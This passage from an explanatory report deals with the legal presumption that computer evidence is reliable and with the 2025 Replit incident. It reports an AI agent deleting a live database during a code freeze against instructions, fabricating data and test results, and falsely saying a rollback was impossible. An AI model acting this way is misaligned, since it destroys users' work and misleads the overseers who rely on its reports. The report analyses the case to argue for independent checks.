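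The government has considered changing the presumption, and the Ministry of Justice sought views from January to April 2025 in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*. According to Mayer Brown, the proposals would keep the presumption in some form. Any reform would apply to evidence that software generates, including AI, but not to evidence that a device only records. In December 2025, Thimbleby's *A framework to update the Common Law presumption* still described the presumption as current law.

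A nurse at an English clinic could face the same problem as the subpostmasters. If a patient died and the AI system's records showed her entering 50 mg instead of 5 mg, a criminal court would initially presume that the system was working. Her best defence would be the clinic's word-for-word log of what she typed, which is another reason for the clinic to keep that log where the provider can't change it.

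### The Replit agent's account of its own work

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin of the company SaaStr was building software with an AI agent on Replit, a platform for writing and running programs, when the agent deleted the live database. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry says this happened during a code freeze, when no changes are allowed, and after repeated instructions to leave things alone. The agent also reportedly made up data and test results.

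Lemkin then asked whether he could undo the deletion with a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state. LatestLY's *Replit AI goes rogue* reproduces posts in which he wrote that Replit had told him this was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried it anyway, and it worked. According to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), he thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the available options.

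Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database and called this "Unacceptable". He said Replit would automatically separate development and live databases, improve its rollback system, and add a mode that let users plan with the agent without it changing anything.

These accounts come from a customer and a company, and no independent investigator has examined the logs. The deletion is well supported, because Masad had every reason to deny it if it hadn't happened. The evidence for the false claim about the rollback is Lemkin's report, though his recovery of the data is consistent with it. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* quotes what appears to be Replit's documentation, which says that a rollback includes database changes. But the passage refers to the development environment, so it doesn't settle what information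 the agent should have had about the live one. The failure of Lita's memory in 2026 is a better documented AI case, because Lita's developers had complete logs and the source code, but it did far less harm.

The agent's explanation of its behaviour is much weaker evidence than either man's account. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and rated the seriousness of the data loss at 95 out of 100 when asked for a score. A language model can write a plausible reason for an action whether or not that was the real cause. To find the cause, an investigator would need the commands the agent ran and the information it had at the time.

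The invented test results made the software look better than it was, while the false answer about the rollback made the damage look worse. Lemkin therefore couldn't have corrected for the errors by assuming that the agent always exaggerated its success. If he had believed the answer about the rollback, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

Unlike the subpostmasters, Lemkin could access the records himself, so he didn't have to rely on what the agent told him. A script that counted the database's rows every few minutes, using a login the agent couldn't control, would have revealed the deletion almost at once. Running the tests outside the agent's control would have exposed the invented results.

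A clinic could run the same kind of count on its store. It should also practise restoring a copy of the store before anything goes wrong, then check a few hundred of the restored records against its log. Staff who have seen a restore succeed won't have to ask the system whether one is possible.
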